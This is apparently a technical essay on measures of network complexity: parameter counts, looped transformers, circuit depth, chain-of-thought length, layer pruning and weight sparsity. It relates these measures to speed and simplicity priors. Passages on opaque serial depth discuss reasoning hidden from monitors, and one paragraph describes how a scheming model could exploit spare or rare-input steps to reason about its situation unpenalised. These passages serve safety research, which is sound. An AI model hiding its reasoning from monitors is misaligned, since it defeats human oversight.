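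In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li tested finished models on 1,400 factual questions, graded from well known to very obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. One of Li's filters removed any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This would strengthen almost any correlation between size and score, so it weakens the evidence for that broader link, but it doesn't obviously favour total parameters over active ones.

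*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on error that depends on the active parameters and on a routing term, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. The total parameter count doesn't appear in the bound. Real models may still do better than the bound by using their idle weights as storage, and Li's scores suggest that they do.

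### More work with the same parameters

In looped models, by contrast, running time can increase with almost no change in program length. Ouro's weights are the same whether a token passes through them once or four times, so the program grows only by the few bits needed to state the number of passes. Under Levin's measure, quadrupling the running time adds two bits. The extra passes have a large effect on the function. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 41% on MMLU after one pass, 60% after two and 67% after four. Scores declined slightly beyond four passes, the most it had used in training.

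Zhu and colleagues report that the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match standard transformers of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. They call this a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency. The Ouro models do not save operations, because their four passes require about 5.6 and 10.4 billion weight uses per token, more than the models they match. Other developers trained the comparison models, using different data.

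Their controlled experiments reveal more about what the extra passes do. To test factual storage, they trained small models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information about these people each model had stored. Looped and unlooped models both stored about two bits per parameter. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites the finding that looping leaves capacity unchanged, and measures at which stage of the computation a stored fact becomes readable inside the network.

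The calculation task consisted of nested arithmetic problems modulo 23, which the network had to answer without writing down any steps. The table gives accuracy in percent on the longest problems in each of three training sets.

| Stored layers × passes | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 × 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
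| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

Looped models always beat unlooped models with the same stored layers, as expected given the extra computation. More surprisingly, three layers run four times also beat twelve separate layers that used the same amount of computation, by 92% to 35% on the hardest set. The twelve-layer network could have computed the same function, since its layers could have been copies of one another, but training didn't find that solution. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that sharing weights leaves a much smaller set of functions to search, and that the repeated procedure the task needs is easier to find there. If so, the restriction acts like a simplicity prior, removing functions that need a long description and leaving those that a short loop can express. Looped models also needed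 fewer examples than unlooped ones on questions that chain three facts together.

Whether this advantage carries over to ordinary text is less clear. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models in which every token passed through 20 layers, but some models stored all 20 separately and others stored a shared block that ran two, four or eight times. The looped models had about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an unlooped model of equal width, at nearly the same number of FLOPs per token. To say what a pass is worth, they fitted the loss to an effective parameter count,

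N_once + r^φ × N_rec.

With φ = 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks, and with φ = 0 the extra passes would add nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are therefore about as good as 1.9 different blocks, and eight passes about as good as 2.6. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as an unlooped one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped one with a billion.

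Neither count alone predicts the loss. Counting only parameters would ignore the benefit of the extra passes, and counting only operations would treat all 20-layer models as equal, even though the looped ones did consistently worse. The exponent also varies with the loop's design and the training method. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the loop two parallel channels for carrying information from one pass to the next, and fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut that trains only the later passes directly.

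They found no consistent difference between their looped and unlooped models on mathematics and reasoning tasks, and left the question open. Two other studies did find a difference. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a four-layer block run up to 12 times became more accurate in proportion to the logarithm of the total depth, and on simple synthetic reasoning tasks, depth from looping counted 1.19 times as much as depth from new layers. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports preliminary results in which looping helped with mathematics but did little for commonsense questions that require stored knowledge. Adding banks of stored parameters narrowed that gap.

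The experiments agree most on recall of facts, which depends on how many weights a network stores, regardless of how often it uses them. Multi-step calculation benefits from more computation per token, but the size of the benefit depends on the task and the training. Schwethelm and colleagues' models were too small to show how large it is for general language models.

### How many parameters a function needs

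Developers fix the parameter count and the number of operations in a forward pass before training begins. In a dense network of a given design, every function that training could produce has the same number of parameters and takes the same number of operations per token. Two of these functions can therefore differ in size only in how much of the network they need, and the parameter count gives only an upper bound on that amount.

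Distillation can lower the bound by training a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the student succeeds, the function can be computed with fewer parameters than the teacher has, at least on the inputs tested. Failure is only weak evidence that the function requires more parameters than the student has, because training may have missed weights that would work.

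The trend across published models suggests that the surplus is often large. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tracks capability density, a language model's ability per parameter. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) explains this measure in terms of distillation, as the smallest parameter count that reaches the same error, divided by the model's actual parameter count. It reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months in a fit to 29 openly available models. At that rate, a new model could match a year-old one with about a twelfth of the parameters.

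The exact rate is uncertain. *Densing Law of LLMs* states that nobody can yet measure the absolute capability of a model, so its densities are relative and depend on common benchmarks. Li illustrates the trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That tenfold reduction in parameters over three years implies that density doubles about every 11 months, far slower than the law's rate, unless much smaller models from 2026 would also have matched the 2023 model. Models with equal scores can also compute different functions, so the smaller model may match the larger one on the benchmarks and behave differently everywhere else.

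Rare facts can't be derived from other knowledge, so better training doesn't reduce the information needed to store them. Someone who knows only that an institution dates from between 1500 and 2025, for example, still needs about nine bits to specify the year. Li compared 100 open models by release date and found that scores on his questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law would have predicted 1.29 points. He concludes that skills such as reasoning and following instructions need fewer parameters than they used to, while facts do not. A parameter count may therefore overstate the description length of a skill many times over and still be a fair guide to how many obscure facts a network can hold.

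## Depth and the number of steps in sequence

A network's shortest possible running time depends on how many steps it must do in sequence. Neither the parameter count nor the number of operations measures this, because operations that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. For example, adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so one processor working alone needs 1,023 steps. With 512 processors, the same additions take only ten steps. The first step adds the numbers in pairs to get 512 sums, the second adds those in pairs to get 256, and so on until one sum is left.

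### Layers and circuit depth

A network's layers run in order, so their number is the obvious measure of serial time, but "layer" has no fixed definition. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain one. They define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, where each gate performs one elementary operation on one or two numbers. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out giant lookup tables. Their figures, like other measured sizes, are upper bounds derived from the network as built.

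The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes 4, because each unit must also add four products, which requires two rounds of pairwise addition. The output takes 3, for a total of 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion.

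Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the number of tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. The table applies it to a network with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 that reads 131,072 tokens, and compares two ways of enlarging the network.

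| | Original | Twice the width | Twice the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layers | 64 billion | 258 billion | 129 billion |
| FLOPs per token, without attention | 129 billion | 515 billion | 258 billion |
| Steps in sequence | 6,880 | 7,200 | 13,760 |

Doubling the width quadruples the weights and the operations but lengthens the longest path by less than 5%. Idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model should also add little depth, because experts are arranged in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such models are probably shallower than dense ones. Their software gave a depth of 4,096 for a sparse model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But the sparse model had only 28 layers, and its depth was measured for an input of 512 tokens, while Gemma's was measured for its maximum input length, so the comparison doesn't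 isolate the effect of the experts.

Circuit depth can also exaggerate serial computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has far more depth per layer than most open models, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition of depth, which counts a long chain of tiny operations in full even if the chain makes up very little of the model's work.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

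A standard transformer has the same number of layers for ten tokens as for a hundred thousand, which limits what it can compute in one pass. Theorists describe this limit with TC0, the class of problems that threshold circuits of one fixed depth can solve for every input length, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially. A threshold gate reads any number of bits and returns 1 if enough of them are 1, so it can combine information from all tokens in a single step, much as attention does. Two-input gates would need about log n steps for n tokens, which is why the formula above contains log₂ S. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass.

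In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study two problems that lie outside TC0 if standard conjectures hold. The first is recognising a regular language, which covers any yes-or-no question about a sequence that a machine with fixed memory can answer by reading the sequence once. Tracking five cups while someone shuffles them is an example. The second is graph connectivity, or deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of links.

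They prove that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for both. The cups show why so few suffice. A transformer can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as in the addition of 1,024 numbers, and each round halves the number that remain. For n symbols, their construction needs

4 log₂ n + 5 layers,

with the logarithm rounded up. So 32 layers can handle 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (The introduction to their paper gives 107 and 440,000, which do not follow from this formula.) For graph connectivity, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about two billion. However, the input must also contain n³ blank tokens as working space, which means two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for two billion. The serial time is short only because the amount of parallel work is enormous.

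Width is a poor substitute for depth on these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. They also trained networks of various depths and widths on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects and measured how many shuffles each network could track with at least 95% accuracy. Adding about five layers doubled that number, while doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. By their fit, a six-layer network of width 1,024 can track about 30 shuffles. Tracking 60 would take about five more layers, or a width of about 18,000, far beyond the range they tested.

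The theory matched training closely here, but shuffles are an unusually clean task. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls relating such worst-case results to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

### Written reasoning as running time

A language model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps in sequence than the depth of one pass allows. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer can re-enter at the first. To track the cups, the model can write down their order after every shuffle, which takes only a little work per token. But the number of tokens has to grow with the task. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes only about log n tokens of reasoning remains within TC0, whereas one with about log n layers can solve problems outside TC0.

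In the 80-layer example, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 69 million sequential steps, all computed with the same weights. Compared with a single pass, Levin's measure would add about 13 bits for the extra time, while a penalty proportional to the number of steps would be 10,000 times as large. So a statement about a reasoning model's speed means little unless it is clear whether it refers to one pass or the whole answer.

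Most of the recent growth in serial computation has come from longer answers. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth per pass has grown slowly in open models, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through the computation that passes through no readable step, such as a written token. If a chain of reasoning needs more sequential steps than this, the model has to write part of it down, where a monitor can check it. The figure depends heavily on what counts as readable, even when the total number of steps stays the same. DiffusionGemma, for example, writes a block of text all at once and revises it over many rounds.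 *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at no more than 23,571 if the intermediate drafts count as readable and no more than 608,016 if they don't. The bound for a comparable model that writes one token at a time is 21,235.

### Double descent and the two meanings of speed

The answer to a dispute about how well speed priors generalise depends on whether speed means total work or serial time. The dispute concerns double descent, the pattern in which error on new data falls as networks get larger, rises to a peak at about the size where a network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again.

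In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger equates larger models with slower ones because they need more computation. Selecting the fastest model that fits the data would then mean selecting the smallest one, which is at the peak of test error in double descent. On this reading, double descent is experimental evidence that speed priors generalise badly.

A commenter replied that these experiments vary the width of the networks, and that networks of equal depth take about the same time to run. Hubinger's argument holds if speed means total operations, as it does for a prior on circuit size, because a wider network is then slower. But widening a network adds only a few rounds of addition per layer to the steps in sequence, so the experiments hardly test speed if it is measured by those steps.

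Widening a network of fixed depth increases both its parameters and its total operations. So even if speed is measured by total operations, the peak is as much evidence against a preference for few parameters as against a preference for speed. Anyone who treats parameter count as a proxy for description length would then have to conclude that simplicity priors also generalise badly.

Hubinger himself suggests that defenders of speed priors could measure depth instead. He notes that scaling experiments found models performed equally well across a very wide range of width-to-depth ratios, so a heavy penalty on depth need not make models worse. He concedes that this defends only half of the possible speed priors, those on circuit depth and maximum running time, and not those on circuit size and average running time.

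The trade between width and depth also has limits. Networks that perform equally well overall can still differ on particular tasks, and for tracking shuffles, replacing depth takes a very large amount of extra width. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 openly available base models and found that deeper ones generally scored better, even after controlling for other measures of scale.

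### Networks that can stop early

The double descent argument compares networks of different shapes. Within one architecture, training does not directly favor functions that finish in fewer layers, because every layer runs on every input and the training loss measures only the predictions. If a network has computed its answer after 20 of 80 layers, the other 60 still run, and a layer that passes its input on unchanged takes as long as one that is essential to the answer.

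Some designs do let the number of steps vary and penalize additional steps. In adaptive computation time, proposed by Alex Graves in 2016, a network repeats a step and produces a number between zero and one after each repetition. It stops when these numbers add up to almost one, and the loss includes a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions. PonderNet, from 2021, instead produces a probability of stopping at each step. One term of its loss pulls the stopping times towards a geometric distribution, in which each later stopping time is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.8 and the network always stops at the same step, stopping one step later adds about a third of a bit to this term, before any weighting. This penalty is proportional to time, unlike the one in Schmidhuber's speed prior.

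Early-exit networks attach an output layer to each of several hidden layers and stop once one gives a sufficiently confident answer. Looped models can vary their number of passes. The number may depend on the length of the input, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, or on a trained gate, as in Ouro. Standard language models have no explicit mechanism of this kind, as Csordás and colleagues point out, but their written reasoning can vary in length. A length penalty in reinforcement learning directly penalizes the sequential steps between tokens, but not those within a pass.

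A penalty on variable running time must use either the maximum over all inputs or the average over the training inputs. Suppose 99% of inputs take 10 steps and the rest take 1,000, so the average is about 20. Spending 50 extra steps on every easy input raises the average to about 69 but leaves the maximum at 1,000. If one hard input in a million takes 1,000 extra steps instead, the maximum doubles and the average rises by only 0.001.

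With a penalty on the maximum number of steps, a schemer could use any steps an input leaves spare to reason about its situation without increasing the penalty. With a penalty on the average, all such reasoning in training would increase the penalty, but only slightly if the schemer did it only on rare inputs. Circuit depth corresponds to the maximum. For a standard forward pass on inputs of a given length, the maximum and the average are equal, so the choice between them matters only where the number of steps can vary.

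### Removing layers

A network may not need all the layers it runs. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the block whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input, connected the layers on either side, and trained the model a little further to repair some of the damage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat until they had removed about 45–55% of the layers from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 or 20% from Qwen models. It then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing any layers lowered accuracy.

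Later experiments found the same contrast between knowledge and calculation. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing a single critical layer from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reduced mathematics accuracy by 60–80%, while the most damaging single removal reduced accuracy on trivia questions by 10–30%. The size of the loss also depends on the form of the test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing an early layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on multiple-choice mathematics questions by at most six percentage points, although more layers mattered for these questions than for a test of common sense.

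Retraining restores only part of the performance lost when layers are removed. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers that the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require a written answer, such as mathematics and programming. Retraining all its remaining weights on GSM8K math problems raised its score on that test from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. This was a small amount of retraining, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible. But they also tested a public model that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed, and it kept only about half of the original model's GSM8K score.

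Longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing layers. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, gave pruned models 512 to 8,192 tokens to reason about hard mathematics and science questions. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved with more tokens. With two or three removed, extra tokens hardly helped, although its MMLU score declined only gradually. A second model, s1.1-7B, did much worse after losing a single layer. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning, and pruned models often rechecked the same step repeatedly.

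These failures don't prove that the problems require so many steps per pass, because errors also accumulate over a long answer. If the accuracy of each step drops from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of 1,000 correct steps in a row drops from 37% to 0.004%. But accumulation can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of the network still reduced accuracy substantially.

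### How much of their depth models use

Csordás and colleagues studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the network, the later layers' contributions changed little, but the next-token prediction did change. The late layers seem to adjust the output largely independently instead of building on one another's results. The model did not use more of its depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions that chain more facts together. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more, smaller steps.

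Some of these measurements rest on only 10 or 20 examples each. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds that Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth, including versions trained for reasoning, but calls for more robust ways to measure this. The pattern may also depend on training. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for deeper calculations, especially with a design that reuses the same layers.

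If late layers barely depend on one another, many of them could run in parallel, which would reduce the number of steps in sequence without removing any weights or operations. The number of layers is therefore only an upper bound on the serial steps that a trained model needs, and probably a loose one for many tokens. If finishing early brings no reward, we would also expect the finding that easy problems use as much depth as hard ones.

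Removing layers reveals less about program length because it takes away weights, operations and serial steps together, and the loss of any of them could cause a drop in accuracy. Repeating some of the remaining layers in place of the missing ones, and then retraining, would keep the depth and the operations while still saving weights. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of looped and unlooped models on nested arithmetic comes close to this test. Gromov and colleagues' result gives an upper bound for MMLU by showing that roughly half of the layers in Llama-2-70B are enough to come close to its original score. But a layer that can't be removed may still have a short description, for instance if it is nearly a copy of its neighbour, so the number of layers needed for a task does not determine the number of bits needed.

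## Nonzero weights: pruned and sparsely trained networks

Counting nonzero weights is a finer measure than counting layers, because a layer that a network needs may still consist mostly of weights that it doesn't. Each weight connects one input of a layer to one output, and a weight of zero adds nothing to the output, so it acts as a missing wire. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, draw networks with an edge for every nonzero weight. Allender and colleagues measured a Boolean circuit by counting its connections, and counting nonzero weights seems to do the same for a neural network.

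From here on, sparsity means the share of weights that are zero. A mixture-of-experts model is not sparse in this sense, because the weights of its idle experts are almost all nonzero.

### Score, remove, repair

Pruning sets many of a trained network's weights to zero. It scores each weight by how much removing it would reduce the network's performance, removes the weights with the lowest scores, and trains the rest further to recover the lost performance. The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes pruning by magnitude followed by fine-tuning as the typical method.

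A small weight can still be important if the network's error is very sensitive to it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, return to a score from 1989 that takes this into account. Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the loss depends on small changes to a weight mainly through its curvature. Setting a weight w to zero then raises the loss by about

½ h w²,

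where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 scores only 0.1, so the larger weight goes first. Computing h exactly for billions of weights is too expensive. Jang and colleagues replace it with an average of squared gradients that the training algorithm already keeps.

The formula ignores interactions between weights and holds only for small changes, so it is a poor guide to removing most of a network at once. Jang and colleagues therefore prune in many small steps and keep training in between. When a fraction t of the pruning phase is over, the sparsity is

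S × (1 − (1 − t)³),

where S is the target. With a target of 90%, the network reaches 79% halfway through, and the pace then slows as the remaining weights become harder to spare. On LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, this gave a perplexity of 11.6 at 90% sparsity, compared with 14.1 when they made the same cut in one step before retraining. Perplexity measures error in predicting text. A value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

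### Zeros that save no time

Each removed weight saves a multiplication and an addition, but skipping these operations often doesn't make a real computer faster. Graphics processors load and multiply solid blocks of numbers, and when the zeros are scattered, almost every block still contains some nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues cite speeds for Nvidia's H100 chip of about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply blocks and about 60 trillion on its other units. At best, a program that skipped the zeros on the slower units would match the speed of block multiplication when 6% of the weights were left. In their own tests, this approach was faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

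Removing whole neurons or attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) leaves smaller solid matrices, which run faster on ordinary hardware, but it restricts which weights can be kept. *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that without retraining, accuracy is more likely to drop than with scattered zeros. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested methods that remove whole units at 50 to 99% sparsity and found that most broke down at high sparsity, giving infinite perplexity or no usable model. Several chip makers support a compromise in which two weights in every group of four are zero, and this can at most double the speed of a multiplication.

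Scattered zeros save time when reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, as it does when a model writes a single answer token by token. Jang and colleagues used software made for this case to run LLaMA-2-7B with 95% of its weights removed. It generated text 3.23 times as fast as the original and reduced memory use by a factor of 6.21, both smaller gains than the twentyfold reduction in weights.

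A circuit with fixed wiring needs no gates for a zero weight, wherever that weight is. The number of nonzero weights is therefore a better guide to circuit size than to running time on a graphics processor.

### What a wire costs in gates and bits

A wire in a Boolean circuit carries one bit, whereas a weight multiplies a number, which takes many gates. With 8-bit inputs, long multiplication takes about 150 gates for a 4-bit weight and about 730 for a 16-bit weight, so two networks with the same number of nonzero weights can differ almost fivefold in the gates they need for multiplication. Reused weights and attention add further gates that neither the nonzero count nor the total parameter count reflects.

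The number of nonzero weights also falls short as a description length, because a receiver needs to know where the surviving weights belong. If a fraction p of N weights survives and the pattern has no regularity, specifying the positions takes about N × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose a network has one billion weights and pruning keeps 10% of them at 4 bits each. The values take 0.40 gigabits. Recording their positions takes H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits per original weight, which adds 0.47 gigabits. The total is 0.87 gigabits, compared with 4 gigabits for the dense network at 4 bits per weight, so cutting the weights tenfold cuts the bits only 4.6-fold. Four bits per surviving weight is realistic. When Jang and colleagues rounded the surviving weights in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4 bits, perplexity rose by only 0.18 at 90% sparsity.

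| Weights kept | Values (gigabits) | Positions (gigabits) | Total (gigabits) | Reduction in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | none |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 4.6-fold |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.121 | 33-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 260-fold |

Simple storage formats need more than this. A map with one bit per original weight takes 1 gigabit, and a list of 30-bit addresses for the 100 million remaining weights takes 3 gigabits. A regular pattern needs far less. If pruning removes whole neurons, one bit per neuron is enough to record which remain.

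With 4-bit values, the positions of the nonzero weights take up more than half of the description once fewer than about 15% of the weights remain. As a network becomes sparser, its description becomes more like a circuit's list of Boolean gates, in which nearly all the bits describe wiring.

### How far pruning can go

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) made pruning a topic in the theory of learning as well as an engineering technique. Its experiments used pruning to find small subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that could be trained in isolation from the start and reach test accuracy comparable to the full network's in a comparable number of steps. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, take such tickets as a sign that trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. But the choice of which wires to keep is itself information, and it came from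 pruning the large network, so someone could not simply have trained the small network in the first place.

For large language models, *SparseGPT* (2023) showed that half of the weights could be removed in a single step without retraining. On two models of about 175 billion parameters, it removed 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion, with a negligible increase in perplexity. Later methods made little progress beyond 50 to 60%, and some researchers began to treat this range as a limit of the models themselves.

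Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, blamed the methods instead. Most of these methods pruned one layer at a time, keeping its output close to the original. Small errors build up from layer to layer, and the layers of the best sparse network may not resemble the original's. Lee and colleagues pruned to keep the whole model's prediction error low and reached 90% sparsity without the collapse seen in earlier methods. Jang and colleagues went further by removing weights gradually, as did Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B on the same set of Wikipedia text, where the intact model scores 5.5. The SparseGPT figures come from Jang and colleagues.

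| Method | Tokens of further training | 70% zeros | 90% zeros | 95% zeros | 99% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SparseGPT* | none | 26.0 | 1,514 | 5,619 | failed |
| Lee and colleagues | 67 million | 13.2 | 27.0 | 38.9 | 55.9 |
| Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 67 million | 11.0 | 21.0 | 28.6 | 46.1 |
| Jang and colleagues | 524 million | 7.5 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

Part of the advantage in the last row comes from more training. The method of Jang and colleagues reached only 24.3 at 95% sparsity when trained on 67 million tokens of the text that Lee and colleagues had used.

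Perplexity also makes the pruned models look better than they are. On seven multiple-choice tests, the intact model averages about 60%, and models wrecked by pruning still get about 33%. Jang and colleagues' model scored 52% with 70% of its weights removed and 42% with 90% removed, so at 90% it had lost about two thirds of the intact model's lead over a wrecked one. They also report that performance on school mathematics and open factual questions fell, particularly at extreme sparsity.

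A better test of these networks is whether they beat small dense ones with the same number of weights. Jang and colleagues say that theirs do, but only by a narrow margin. Since a sparse network must also specify where its nonzero weights are, this margin might disappear if size were measured in bits. Other pruned networks do much worse than dense ones of the same size. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, leaving about 7 billion, its perplexity was 11.7. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model has a perplexity of 5.5, and Jang and colleagues reached 11.6 with about 0.7 billion nonzero weights. The number of weights a network seems to need can therefore vary tenfold with the pruning method and the amount of retraining.

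### Fewer weights or less precise ones

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, avoided the problem of repair by training networks that were sparse from the start. They also trained networks with coarsely rounded weights, a technique called quantization, and compared the two. They fitted the loss to

L = a / (N × eff)^b + c / D^d + e,

where N is the number of parameters including zeros, D is the amount of training data, and a, b, c, d and e are constants. The multiplier eff is the share of a normal 16-bit parameter that each compressed one is worth.

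| | Multiplier | Bits per parameter for values | Bits per parameter for positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% zeros, 16-bit values | 0.871 | 8 | 1 |
| 75% zeros, 16-bit values | 0.622 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.923 | 4 | 0 |
| 2-bit weights | 0.702 | 2 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights | 0.466 | 1 | 0 |

A network with three quarters of its weights at zero predicts as well as a dense one with 62% as many parameters (a multiplier of 0.62), so each nonzero weight is equivalent to about 2.5 weights in a dense network. Quantization clearly makes better use of bits, however. The 4-bit network uses as many bits for values as the network with 75% zeros, needs none for positions and has a much higher multiplier. Even the 2-bit network does better, with less than half as many bits in total.

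The result is closer when counting operations, because sparsity saves multiplications and rounding only the weights does not. Frantar and colleagues therefore also rounded the numbers passed between layers, so that each multiplication takes less computation. With 8 bits for both, the multiplier was 0.857, about the same as for 50% sparsity with the same amount of computation. With 4 bits it was 0.747, compared with 0.622 for 75% sparsity. They expect sparsity to become more competitive if lower precision becomes standard. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) points out that their sparsity experiments were limited and did not combine sparsity with rounding.

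### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used sparsity to make networks easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

To measure how much of a sparsely trained network a simple behavior needs, researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task with all the others held at their average values. The circuits they found in sparsely trained models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those from dense models with the same overall prediction error.

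One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the point where the string has to close. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them.

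Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance, which suggests that the network really uses them. A circuit for nested lists provides further evidence. It judges depth by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

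For a fixed total number of weights, sparser models made worse predictions. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A network can therefore have few nonzero weights and still need a lot of computation to run on existing hardware.

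Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its readability. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the greater choice of positions for those weights. In a network with ten million nonzero weights, recording each position takes about 8.1 bits if one in a hundred weights is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if one in a thousand is. The wider network has the same number of wires, but its description is about 33 million bits longer.

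### More features than neurons

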